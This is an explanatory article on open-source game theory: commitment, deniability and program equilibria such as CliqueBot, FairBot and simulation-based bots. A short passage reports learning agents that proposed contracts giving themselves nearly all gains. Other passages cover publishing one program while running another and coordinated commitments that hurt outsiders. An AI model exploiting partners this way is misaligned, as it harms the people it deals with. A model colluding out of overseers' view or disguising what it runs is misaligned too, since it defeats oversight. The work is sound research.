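# Commitment and deniability among agents that can read each other's source code

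## What is a game between agents that read each other's code?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action for its player. The study of such games is often called open-source game theory. It is a branch of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and it grew out of a puzzle about cooperation in the 1980s. Program games also provide an exact setting for studying an older question in economics and biology about what an agent gains by binding itself, or by hiding its motives, when others can see how it will behave.

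### Binding oneself and hiding one's motives

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that bargaining power often belongs to the party that has given up its freedom to concede, rather than to the stronger or cleverer party. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, who gets a better price by making some of his own options worse. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

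The bet is a commitment, meaning a restriction on one's own later choices that one cannot undo once others have responded to it. It works only if the seller sees and understands it. A seller who doesn't know about the bet may hold out for $19,000, which the buyer would have accepted before the bet but now cannot. Schelling calls the bet in that case a "needless surrender of flexibility". The bet also fails if the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to release the buyer from it.

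Deniability, by contrast, is the ability to act on a motive while others cannot establish that one has it. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed self-deception, a false belief about one's own motives or intentions, as a way of getting it. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he reasoned that where deceit pays, natural selection will favour animals that can spot deceivers. Self-deception would then spread, because a deceiver who believes the false story does not show the small signs of nervousness or effort that may betray one who knows the truth. Psychologists still argue over the evidence for this, but there is some support for the premise that liars give themselves away. *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd 2009) cites the psychologist Paul Ekman's report that people find it hard to lie without revealing it through facial expressions they cannot consciously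 control.

How much others can observe of an agent's disposition matters both to Schelling's buyer, who needs them to see his commitment, and to Trivers's deceiver, who needs them to miss the deception. An agent's disposition is what it would do in each situation it might face, including against each kind of opponent.

### Two games

Two small games illustrate most of the issues. In each table, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

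| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

| Chicken | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Go straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice for each player such that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect. Defecting gives a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the other defects). Both players therefore get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

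Chicken represents two drivers heading towards each other. In Schelling's version, two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. There are two equilibria without randomness, in which one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 3. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, swerving gives an average payoff of 1 + *q* and going straight gives 3*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/2, so if both drivers toss a fair coin, neither can do better by choosing differently. Each then gets 1.5 on average, and they crash one time in four.

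A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. In Chicken it is 1, because a player can still swerve when the opponent is sure to go straight. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, calls it the threat point, since it measures how hard the others can punish the player.

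Schelling's tactic works well in Chicken. If a driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other can only choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for 0, so the other swerves and the first driver gets 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment achieves nothing, since a player bound to cooperate invites exploitation and a player bound to defect gets the same 0 as without the commitment. Concealment, however, is useful there. Myagkov and Orbell observe in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that people have reason to look for partners who will cooperate and to avoid the rest. Each person therefore has reason to appear cooperative and to see through the same appearance in others. A defector gets 3 if the partner mistakes it for a cooperator, but if the partner sees through it, it gets 0 or the partner refuses to play.

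### The program game

A program game can be built on any ordinary base game, such as either of these two. First, the players write their programs without knowing what the others are writing. They then exchange the code, which nobody can change afterward. Each program runs with the code of the other programs as its input. Finally, each player takes the action their program outputs, and the base game's table gives the payoffs.

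In the third step, the program, not its author, reads the other side's code. The author can respond to what the other side has submitted only through instructions already in the program. Submitting a program is therefore a commitment in Schelling's sense. The commitment can also be conditional, because the program's action can depend on what the other side has committed to.

For two players, let *p* and *q* be the programs, and let *p*(*q*) be the action that *p* puts out on reading *q*. The first player's payoff is then *u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)). The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if, for every program *p*′ that the first player might have submitted instead,

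*u*₁(*p*′(*q*), *q*(*p*′)) ≤ *u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)),

and if the matching condition holds for the second player. Where programs randomise, expected payoffs take the place of payoffs. With more than two players, each program receives the texts of all the others. As Tennenholtz notes, a program equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The term *q*(*p*′) distinguishes this equilibrium from equilibrium in the base game. When a player in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma switches from cooperating to defecting, the opponent's action stays the same. When a player switches from *p* to *p*′, the opponent's program reads a different text and may act differently. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* makes the point that information matters more here than timing. In the usual sense, two players move simultaneously if neither knows the other's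 action when choosing. Two programs may run at the same moment, yet each can depend on facts about how the other will choose.

### Where the idea came from

David Gauthier had already argued in *Morals by Agreement* that a rational person would become a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with others of the same kind and defects against everyone else, and would make this disposition public. The only alternative in Gauthier's game is the "straightforward maximizer", who always defects. Wärneryd objects that this leaves out other dispositions, such as cooperating with both kinds or only with the straightforward one. Once those two are added, Gauthier's original pair must also specify how to treat them, which makes further dispositions possible, and so on without end.

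Wärneryd proves that if players have two or more actions to choose from, no game can both let them observe each other's strategies and allow every logically conceivable strategy. Suppose there were a complete set of strategies, each of them a rule that names an action against every strategy in the set. Now take the rule that, against each strategy *s*, chooses a different action from the one *s* chooses against itself. This rule differs from every *s* in its action against *s*, so it is not in the set, and the set is not complete.

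Programs avoid this problem because the game allows only rules that can be written as working programs. A program is a finite text, and it can take any other finite text as input, including one its author never thought of. The contrary rule in Wärneryd's proof is easy to state in words, but a program written to follow it would never finish when it met itself, because it would have to work out its own action in order to do the opposite.

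Conditioning on texts also avoids a problem with conditioning directly on actions, which is that two people's plans may fit no outcome or more than one. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a vacation. If one will go exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays home, no outcome fits both plans. If each will go exactly when the other does, two outcomes fit: both go or both stay home. Nigel Howard's theory of metagames (1971) avoided this problem by letting only one player at a time condition on the other. A program's text exists before anybody acts, so both sides can condition on each other's text at once.

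The economist R. Preston McAfee worked out a game between programs that read each other in an unpublished article in 1984. J. V. Howard of the London School of Economics (not the Howard of the metagames) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's article only as the paper was about to go to print. Howard borrowed the game theorist Ken Binmore's image of players who wear their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a single integer that encodes an entire program. The paper describes a tournament of masked players who cannot tell each other apart but can read how each opponent thinks, and an appendix prints a short BASIC program that recognises its own listing. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, now usually called CliqueBot, makes cooperation stable in a single round of the Prisoner's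 Dilemma.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, restated the idea with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and extended it to other two-player games. Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" and proved a general theorem, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that can be read or compared. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld tells Filan that the idea was reinvented about three times after it was first proposed.

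The models differ in how they treat a program that never stops. Without a rule for this case, a player could escape punishment by submitting a program that keeps its opponent's program running forever. Howard requires an answer within a set time or number of steps. Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which takes effect if the machine produces nothing usable, and admits that the choice of default is arbitrary. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always stop. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows general programs but reduces the payoffs according to how long the computation takes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines no payoff for a set of programs that fail to stop, and adds restrictions that keep players from stalling on purpose.

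### What reading the source reveals

"Reading the source" can refer to five different things, and an agent may be open in one respect and closed in another.

A player can have an opponent's source code without knowing what the program will do. Howard points out that players who know each other's algorithms may still be unable to forecast each other's play, because working out what a program does can take longer than the reader has. A reader with more time can forecast more opponents, but for any fixed time limit, some programs will take longer to predict.

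Rubinstein distinguishes an opponent's type, which is an algorithm, from the opponent's preferences. In the standard program game, the players know each other's goals because the payoff table is common knowledge, but their programs need not contain those goals. A one-line program that always defects might come from a greedy, spiteful or careless author. Filan remarks that the earliest programs in this literature follow a hard-coded rule rather than calculating expected payoffs. For many purposes, an agent reading the code does not need to know the goal behind it. In Schelling's example, the bet settles the price even if the seller knows that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer.

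A program may also use private inputs. Suppose a bidding program is written to bid up to a figure stored in a file. A rival who has only the code learns the rule but not the limit. Howard defines a program to include any stored data, so a player who remembers earlier games becomes a different type. In Cooper and colleagues' game, programs receive only the opponents' code and random numbers.

A program's random draws can stay hidden even when everything else is visible. Tennenholtz lets a program output probabilities instead of a definite action. In Chicken, an opponent may read that a program swerves half the time without knowing whether it will swerve this time. Cooper and colleagues distinguish between random sequences private to each program and a sequence that all the programs share. They find that programs which run their opponents can reach more equilibria with the shared sequence.

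Last, the published code may not be the code that runs. Tennenholtz's set-up rules this out because a single shared computer compares the same files that it executes. Two parties with their own machines have no such assurance, since either could publish one program and run another. Even with a shared computer, Tennenholtz allows that the computer may only determine which strategies the programs select, without being the authority that carries them out. The formal model assumes that the selected strategies are carried out.

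### A limiting case

Under full transparency, each program receives the exact code that the others run. Few real agents come close to this. People have no source code to share, and Wärneryd doubts that evolution would have given them reliable outward signs of their dispositions, because if every conditional cooperator had a green beard, defectors with green beards would do even better. Trading firms have code, but Oesterheld tells Filan that they keep it from competitors because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. An auctioneer who publishes the auction's rules is transparent in only one direction. The closest examples of mutual transparency are smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically) and, more loosely, states and other institutions whose laws bind them publicly. Oesterheld also imagines a charity that publishes the program it uses to divide its donations.

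The limiting case of perfect code reading is worth studying for the same reason Schelling studied a similar one. Before turning to the practical difficulties of commitment, he considered a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. Since everyone there can make a believable promise, all that remains is a contest to make the first firm offer. Program games make conditional commitments, which are much richer, equally believable. They let us ask which advantages of secrecy depended only on the other side's ignorance, before we consider partial transparency, where a program receives only some evidence about the other's code. They also show which difficulties don't come from ignorance. In Chicken, for example, both drivers can submit programs that go straight whatever they read, and they will crash even though each program reads the other perfectly.

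## What does a commitment gain when the other side can read it?

In Chicken, a program that ignores its opponent's code and always goes straight works like a locked steering wheel. An opponent that picks the best reply to that code swerves, and the first program's author gets 3. The two programs form a program equilibrium, because 3 is the highest payoff in the game and no program can earn more than 1 against one that never swerves.

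The same program would earn less if nobody could read it. Against a driver who swerves half the time, going straight earns 1.5 on average, which is 1.5 less than the program earns when it is read. Economists have debated a similar point about firms that give binding instructions to an agent. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) recounts Katz and Shapiro's argument that instructions do not really change the equilibrium if rivals cannot observe them, and Fershtman and Kalai's later result that even unobserved instructions can change it under a stricter notion of equilibrium.

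In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no unconditional commitment leads to cooperation, even a randomised one. If a program cooperates with probability *a*, the opponent gains one unit by defecting, whatever *a* is. The opponent therefore defects, and the committed player gets −*a*, which is −1 for a program that always cooperates and 0 for one that always defects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about earlier work, noting that promising to stay within a subset of one's actions improves the outcome of some games but not of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

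The opponent stops gaining an extra unit by defecting only if the committed player's action depends on the opponent's program. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, observe that such conditional commitments are usually much harder to construct, because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour. But a program that can read its opponent's source code can make a conditional commitment in a few lines of code.

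### Cooperating only with a copy

CliqueBot, the program that Howard and McAfee found in the 1980s, works as follows:

```
read the opponent's program
if it is identical to this program, character for character:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The program needs its own text for the comparison. Tennenholtz gives every program the texts of all players, including its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses quining, a technique by which a program reconstructs its own text.

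Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. When both players submit it, both comparisons succeed, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program *p*′ instead, the texts no longer match and the opponent's CliqueBot defects. *p*′ then earns −1 by cooperating, 0 by defecting, and something in between by randomising, so the player who switched gets at least 2 less than before. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the other player.

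The proof does not depend on what *p*′ does or how it works. The comparison always finishes because CliqueBot never has to predict its opponent. Barasz and colleagues also call CliqueBot unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect while CliqueBot cooperates. This is because CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates too.

Kalai and colleagues describe a human version in which each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the only options are these two types or going without a lawyer, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does.

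CliqueBot lacks that advantage in the full program game because it recognises only exact copies. If one author leaves an extra space at the end of a line, the programs have the same logic but no longer match, so both defect and the players get 0 instead of 2. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two copy-checking agents that defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of different CliqueBot versions to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". If ten versions were equally common and met at random, each would meet its own version one time in ten and average 0.2.

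An author could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to check that each one cooperates in return, and the author's program would still defect against any program not on the list. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports the view of LaVictoire and colleagues that the exact-copy test is too fragile for practical use. Programs that prove facts about their opponents, or simulate them, avoid this problem.

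The fragility matters less if the programmers can talk beforehand. Kalai and colleagues imagine a real estate office with many different contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They would probably pick different contracts if they didn't talk first, but even a non-binding conversation lets them easily settle on one. CliqueBot is a contract of this kind, since it takes effect only if both parties submit it word for word.

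### Two folk theorems

To adapt CliqueBot to other games, its author replaces "cooperate" with the player's part in an agreed target, and "defect" with whatever holds the other player down to the minmax payoff. Tennenholtz turns this into a general theorem. A set of payoffs, one for each player, can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

- the players can produce these payoffs on average by each choosing an action independently, with or without randomising;
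- every player gets at least their minmax payoff.

Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it.

To prove that every such target is reachable, Tennenholtz writes a single program for all the players to submit. It lists each player's part in the target and how the others can punish each player. If all the texts match, the program plays its owner's part in the target. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player. The deviator then gets at most the minmax payoff, which is no more than the target would have given, so nobody gains by deviating.

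With two players, no equilibrium can pay a player less than the minmax payoff, because either player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff. The opponent can read the program's probabilities but not the result of its random draw, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the program earns at least the minmax payoff on average.

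In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reachable payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (2⅔, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2⅔), whereas the only equilibrium payoff in the ordinary game is (0, 0).

Independent choices cannot reach every outcome that players might want. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call fight-or-relinquish:

| Fight-or-relinquish | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
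| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The minmax payoff is 2 for each player. The best fair arrangement is a coin toss that decides who fights and who relinquishes, which gives each player 5 on average. Without a shared coin, the players sometimes both fight or both relinquish. If each fights with probability *p*, each gets 10*p* − 8*p*² on average, which peaks at 3⅛ when *p* = 5/8. Kalai and colleagues give 3⅛ as the limit of Tennenholtz's theorem in a variant of this game.

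They get to 5 by building the coin toss into the commitments. In a simple version, each player submits a commitment device that names the target and contains a digit, 0 or 1. If both devices name the same target, they compare digits. If the digits match, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. If they differ, the players switch roles. As long as one player picks the digit at random, each result has probability one half, whatever the other player picks, and no outsider has to run the lottery. For lotteries with other odds, each device contains a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the result. The players must choose their numbers before the exchange, because anyone who saw the other's number first could choose one that wins.

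Kalai and colleagues prove that, with such devices, the equilibria of any finite two-player game can reach every pair of average payoffs that a joint lottery over the outcomes can produce, provided each player gets at least their minmax payoff. In fight-or-relinquish, these payoffs form the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). The commitments are voluntary because each player can instead choose an ordinary action, and the other's device cannot react to which action it is.

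| | Tennenholtz | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a player submits | A program that can output probabilities | A device that outputs one definite action |
| When chance enters | As the programs' outputs are carried out, separately for each player | As the players choose their devices |
| Payoffs reached | Those of independent choices, down to the minmax | Those of joint lotteries, down to the minmax |
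| Best equal payoff in fight-or-relinquish | 3⅛ | 5 |

The gap between the two theorems comes from the timing of the randomness. Fortnow notes that Tennenholtz's programs could also reach the larger set if players could randomise over which program to submit, and constructs such programs, which differ only in a random string in their text. The gap disappears in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Average payoffs therefore depend only on how often each side cooperates, and a shared coin makes no further payoffs possible.

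Some punishments work only if the target cannot predict them, so randomising in advance can fail when the other side can read the result. For example, a fashion leader wants to avoid wearing the same style as a copier. If the copier picks the punishing style at random in advance and writes it into its device, the leader's device can read it and choose a different style. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by allowing only devices that cannot react to that part of the other's text. Tennenholtz's programs avoid it by randomising only after they have read each other.

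### Promises and threats

Agents that cannot read each other's code can also make binding promises, but they need another way to make them believable. One way is to interact repeatedly. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma plan to cooperate until somebody defects, a defector gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is then stable only if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in three. Reputation can support cooperation in the same way when partners change, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that it requires accurate monitoring and patient players. Legal contracts work between strangers, but they don't cover every case and are costly to enforce.

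CliqueBot secures cooperation between strangers who meet once and whose behaviour nobody will ever report. Some reliable system must still run the programs and carry out their choices, but it doesn't need to establish what the players agreed or whether anyone broke the agreement, as a court would.

Readable agents can also make promises that depend on each other. Often each side would cooperate if the other were bound to, but neither wants to be bound first. Dafoe and colleagues give the political example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which lets US states commit their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same. Each state acts alone, but together their conditional commitments work like a joint agreement. Two copies of CliqueBot achieve the same thing without either having to go first.

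Such arrangements can benefit the parties at other people's expense. Kalai and colleagues mention retailers who advertise that they will match any competitor's price. Earlier work they cite found that this seemingly competitive offer makes the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, because none can win customers by undercutting the others. Customers then pay more than they would if the sellers competed on price.

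Threats become credible in the same way as promises. This is hard to notice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the punishment is to defect, which is the better action anyway. Suppose instead that two players in Chicken each submit a program that swerves if the other program's text is identical to its own and goes straight otherwise. Both programs swerve, and each player gets 2. A player who switches to a program that always goes straight causes a crash and gets 0, and one who switches to a program that always swerves gets 1, so neither change helps. But the crash also leaves the punishing program's player with 0, when swerving would have given 1. A human driver who made this threat might well back down at the last moment, whereas the program goes straight because its code specifies that action, and the other player could read that code in advance.

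The threat can protect a fair arrangement or an extortionate one, depending only on the target set in the program. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some capabilities for cooperation are closely related to capabilities for coercion.

### Equal and unequal equilibria

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit the same program. If the two submitted texts are identical, the program cooperates with probability 0.4 when playing for the first player and always cooperates when playing for the second. If the texts differ, it defects. When both players submit this program, the first gets 2.6 on average and the second gets 0.2. This is a program equilibrium even though the first player defects 60% of the time, because the second player would get at most 0 by switching programs alone.

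Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that whenever a pair of definite actions is an equilibrium of the base game, the programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium. Two copies of DefectBot therefore get 0 each even under full transparency, as in the ordinary game.

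A theory that allows (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2.6, 0.2) predicts very little about what players will get. The folk theorems show what players can enforce once they have settled on a target, but not how they settle on one. If one player submits the program for an equal split and the other submits the program for the 2.6 to 0.2 split, the texts differ and both programs defect. Both players then get nothing, even if they agree that cooperation beats defection.

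Conditioning on actions instead of texts can allow even more equilibrium outcomes. In Bastianello and Ismail's model, incompatible plans give everyone the worst payoff. They note that with four or more players, any combination of actions can then be an equilibrium, including ones that give some players less than their minmax payoff. The other players can arrange their plans so that no single player can deviate without making the plans incompatible.

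A theory of selection would need assumptions about how the players communicate, bargain or learn. Kalai and colleagues suggest non-binding talk before the commitments, or a limited menu of devices that allows only efficient or fair outcomes. With a limited menu, the dispute becomes who gets to write it. Credible commitments can still lead to unfair outcomes. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which learning agents could propose contracts to each other, and some learned to propose contracts that gave themselves nearly all the gains from cooperation.

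### A program that its owner can rewrite

All of these results assume that nobody can change a program after the exchange. Suppose one player can. This player submits CliqueBot, sees that the opponent has too, and replaces their own copy with DefectBot before the action. The opponent's CliqueBot has already compared the texts and cooperates, so the cheat gets 3 instead of 2. If both players can do this, both will. Their programs then don't commit them to anything, and they are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with 0 each.

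Even a careful reading of a program's code cannot show whether its owner can replace it, because that depends on who controls the machine. If the program contained an instruction to ask its owner for new orders before acting, the other side would see it and could treat the program as uncommitted. But a CliqueBot that its owner can replace has exactly the same text as one that its owner cannot replace.

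The commitment holds only if the program that the other side read is the one that runs, its output determines the action, and neither its owner nor anyone the owner can pay is able to intervene. Schelling's house buyer could not guarantee the last condition, because the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet.

Sun and colleagues describe two ways to assure people that a commitment stays intact. One is a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a particular output. In 2023, such proofs were possible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but running the network with a proof took 10 to 20 times longer than without one. Such a proof rules out a false report of the program's output, but something must still make the owner act on that output.

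The other way is to watch for violations and penalise them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow, in which a third party holds money until the conditions are met, as one device that could serve AI agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching to DefectBot against a cooperator gains 1, so a player who would certainly forfeit a deposit worth more than 1 has no reason to switch. Penalties take fewer resources than proofs, and most real systems in 2023 relied on them, but a fixed deposit fails when the gain from cheating is occasionally far larger than the deposit. Sun and colleagues mention an incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

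*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a more recent proposal, restricts an AI agent's actions but lets its program change. The agent can act only through a checker called the Airlock, and it must submit a proof with each action that the action complies with the contract. In one example, an agent arranging a trip may spend at most 2,000, disclose personal data only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent receives the reason. The other side doesn't have to read or trust the agent, because the same checks apply even if the agent is rewritten. It does have to trust that nobody can alter or bypass the checker.

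Irrevocability also makes mistakes permanent. If two authors agree on CliqueBot and one of them submits it with an extra space, both may notice the error as soon as they exchange programs. They cannot correct it, because a rule that let one of them replace the faulty text could also let the other replace CliqueBot with DefectBot.

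## How can each program's choice depend on the other's?

A sturdier program than CliqueBot would cooperate with any opponent that cooperates with it, however that opponent's author wrote the code. The obvious way to build one is to run the opponent and copy the result:

```
run the opponent's program, with this program as its input
if it cooperates:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

A program that runs its opponent and copies its choice works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, which always cooperate and always defect, because they answer immediately. But if both players submit the copying program, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses an action. The copying rule doesn't determine what they should choose either, since both cooperating and both defecting would satisfy it.

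A program can avoid this regress in two known ways. It can prove a theorem about its opponent instead of running it, or it can sometimes run the opponent and sometimes act without running it, so that the chain of simulations ends.

### Proving that the opponent cooperates

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express facts about programs because a number can encode a program's text.

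FairBot seems to face the same regress. To prove that another FairBot cooperates, it apparently has to prove that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this unnecessary. Write ⊢ *P* for "the system proves *P*", and □*P* for the statement, inside the system, that *P* has a proof. Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

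By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that *P* is true whenever *P* has a proof (□*P* → *P*), it can prove *P* itself. A system cannot in general prove this condition about itself, even though we expect whatever has a proof to be true. If *P* is "0 = 1", for example, □*P* → *P* means that the system never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. A system that proved this would, by Löb's theorem, also prove 0 = 1. No consistent system of this kind can therefore prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

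For FairBot, the condition holds because of how the code works. Let *P* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. FairBot cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.
2. Here the opponent is also FairBot, so a proof of *P* would make FairBot cooperate, and *P* would be true. Anyone can check this from the code, and so can the proof system: ⊢ □*P* → *P*.
3. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ *P*.
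4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. They also give a version that doesn't require the two programs to be identical. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the two programs' code, ⊢ □*A* → *B* and ⊢ □*B* → *A*.
2. Together these give ⊢ (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
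3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each, so ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ *A* and *B*.

The two FairBots can therefore have different source code and be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows what happens to the regress. Critch and colleagues explain that the proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then the FairBots cooperate."

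1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of *P*. Hence ⊢ □Ψ → □*P*.
2. FairBot's code gives ⊢ □*P* → *P*, so ⊢ □Ψ → *P*.
3. This is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives *P*.

A single self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain of "the other proves that I prove". Critch and colleagues compare this sentence to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

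The prophecy is about cooperation only because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. Oesterheld tells Filan that the logic would work with any two labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect". If two programs each choose A when they can prove the other chooses A, and B otherwise, both will choose A, even if that is the worse outcome for both.

### Proofs of limited length

Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program that always finishes, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Andrew Critch closed this gap with *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies to DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

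```
search every text of up to k characters for a proof
    that the opponent cooperates with this program
if there is one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The notation □ₖ*P* means "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters", and *P*(*k*) is a statement that depends on *k*. In Duclaux and colleagues' version of the bounded theorem, if the system can prove □ₖ*P*(*k*) → *P*(*k*) for all *k* above some number, then *P*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters whenever *k* is large enough. If *P*(*k*) is "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate", the condition again follows from the code, so two DupocBots with a large enough limit find the proof and cooperate. Oesterheld notes that the two limits can differ, as long as both are large enough.

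No opponent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and if the system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. An opponent can therefore never get 3 by defecting while DupocBot cooperates. The best remaining payoff is 2, from mutual cooperation, so two DupocBots with a large enough limit form a program equilibrium.

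This argument holds however the opponent works and however well its author has disguised it. A program that looks cooperative but defects cannot fool DupocBot, because no proof of its cooperation exists. But if a program really cooperates and its code is so tangled that every proof of its cooperation is longer than *k*, DupocBot defects and the program gets −1. Critch and colleagues describe DupocBot as rewarding "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation that is easy to verify.

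Programs that randomise can use the same method. Critch and colleagues consider a version that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one. If *q* is at least one half and the limit on the proof search is large enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random draws are independent. At *q* = 0.9, these figures are 80% and 81%.

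The method is hard to use in practice because searching every possible text takes time that grows exponentially with *k*. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter to the theorem, so two DupocBots that try the known proof of their cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only with opponents for which somebody has already found a proof or knows where to look. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, but Filan isn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

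### Simulating the opponent

Running a program is easier than proving theorems about it. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) repairs the program that copies its opponent by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without looking:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program, with this program as its input
    do whatever it does
```

When two of these ε-grounded FairBots meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulated program cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it copies that action, as does each earlier program in the chain, back to the original player. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, not just with probability ε.

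The chain has at least *n* simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so its average length is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.1, the average is 9, and fewer than one chain in a hundred has 44 simulations or more. A smaller ε makes the chains longer, with an average of 99 at ε = 0.01.

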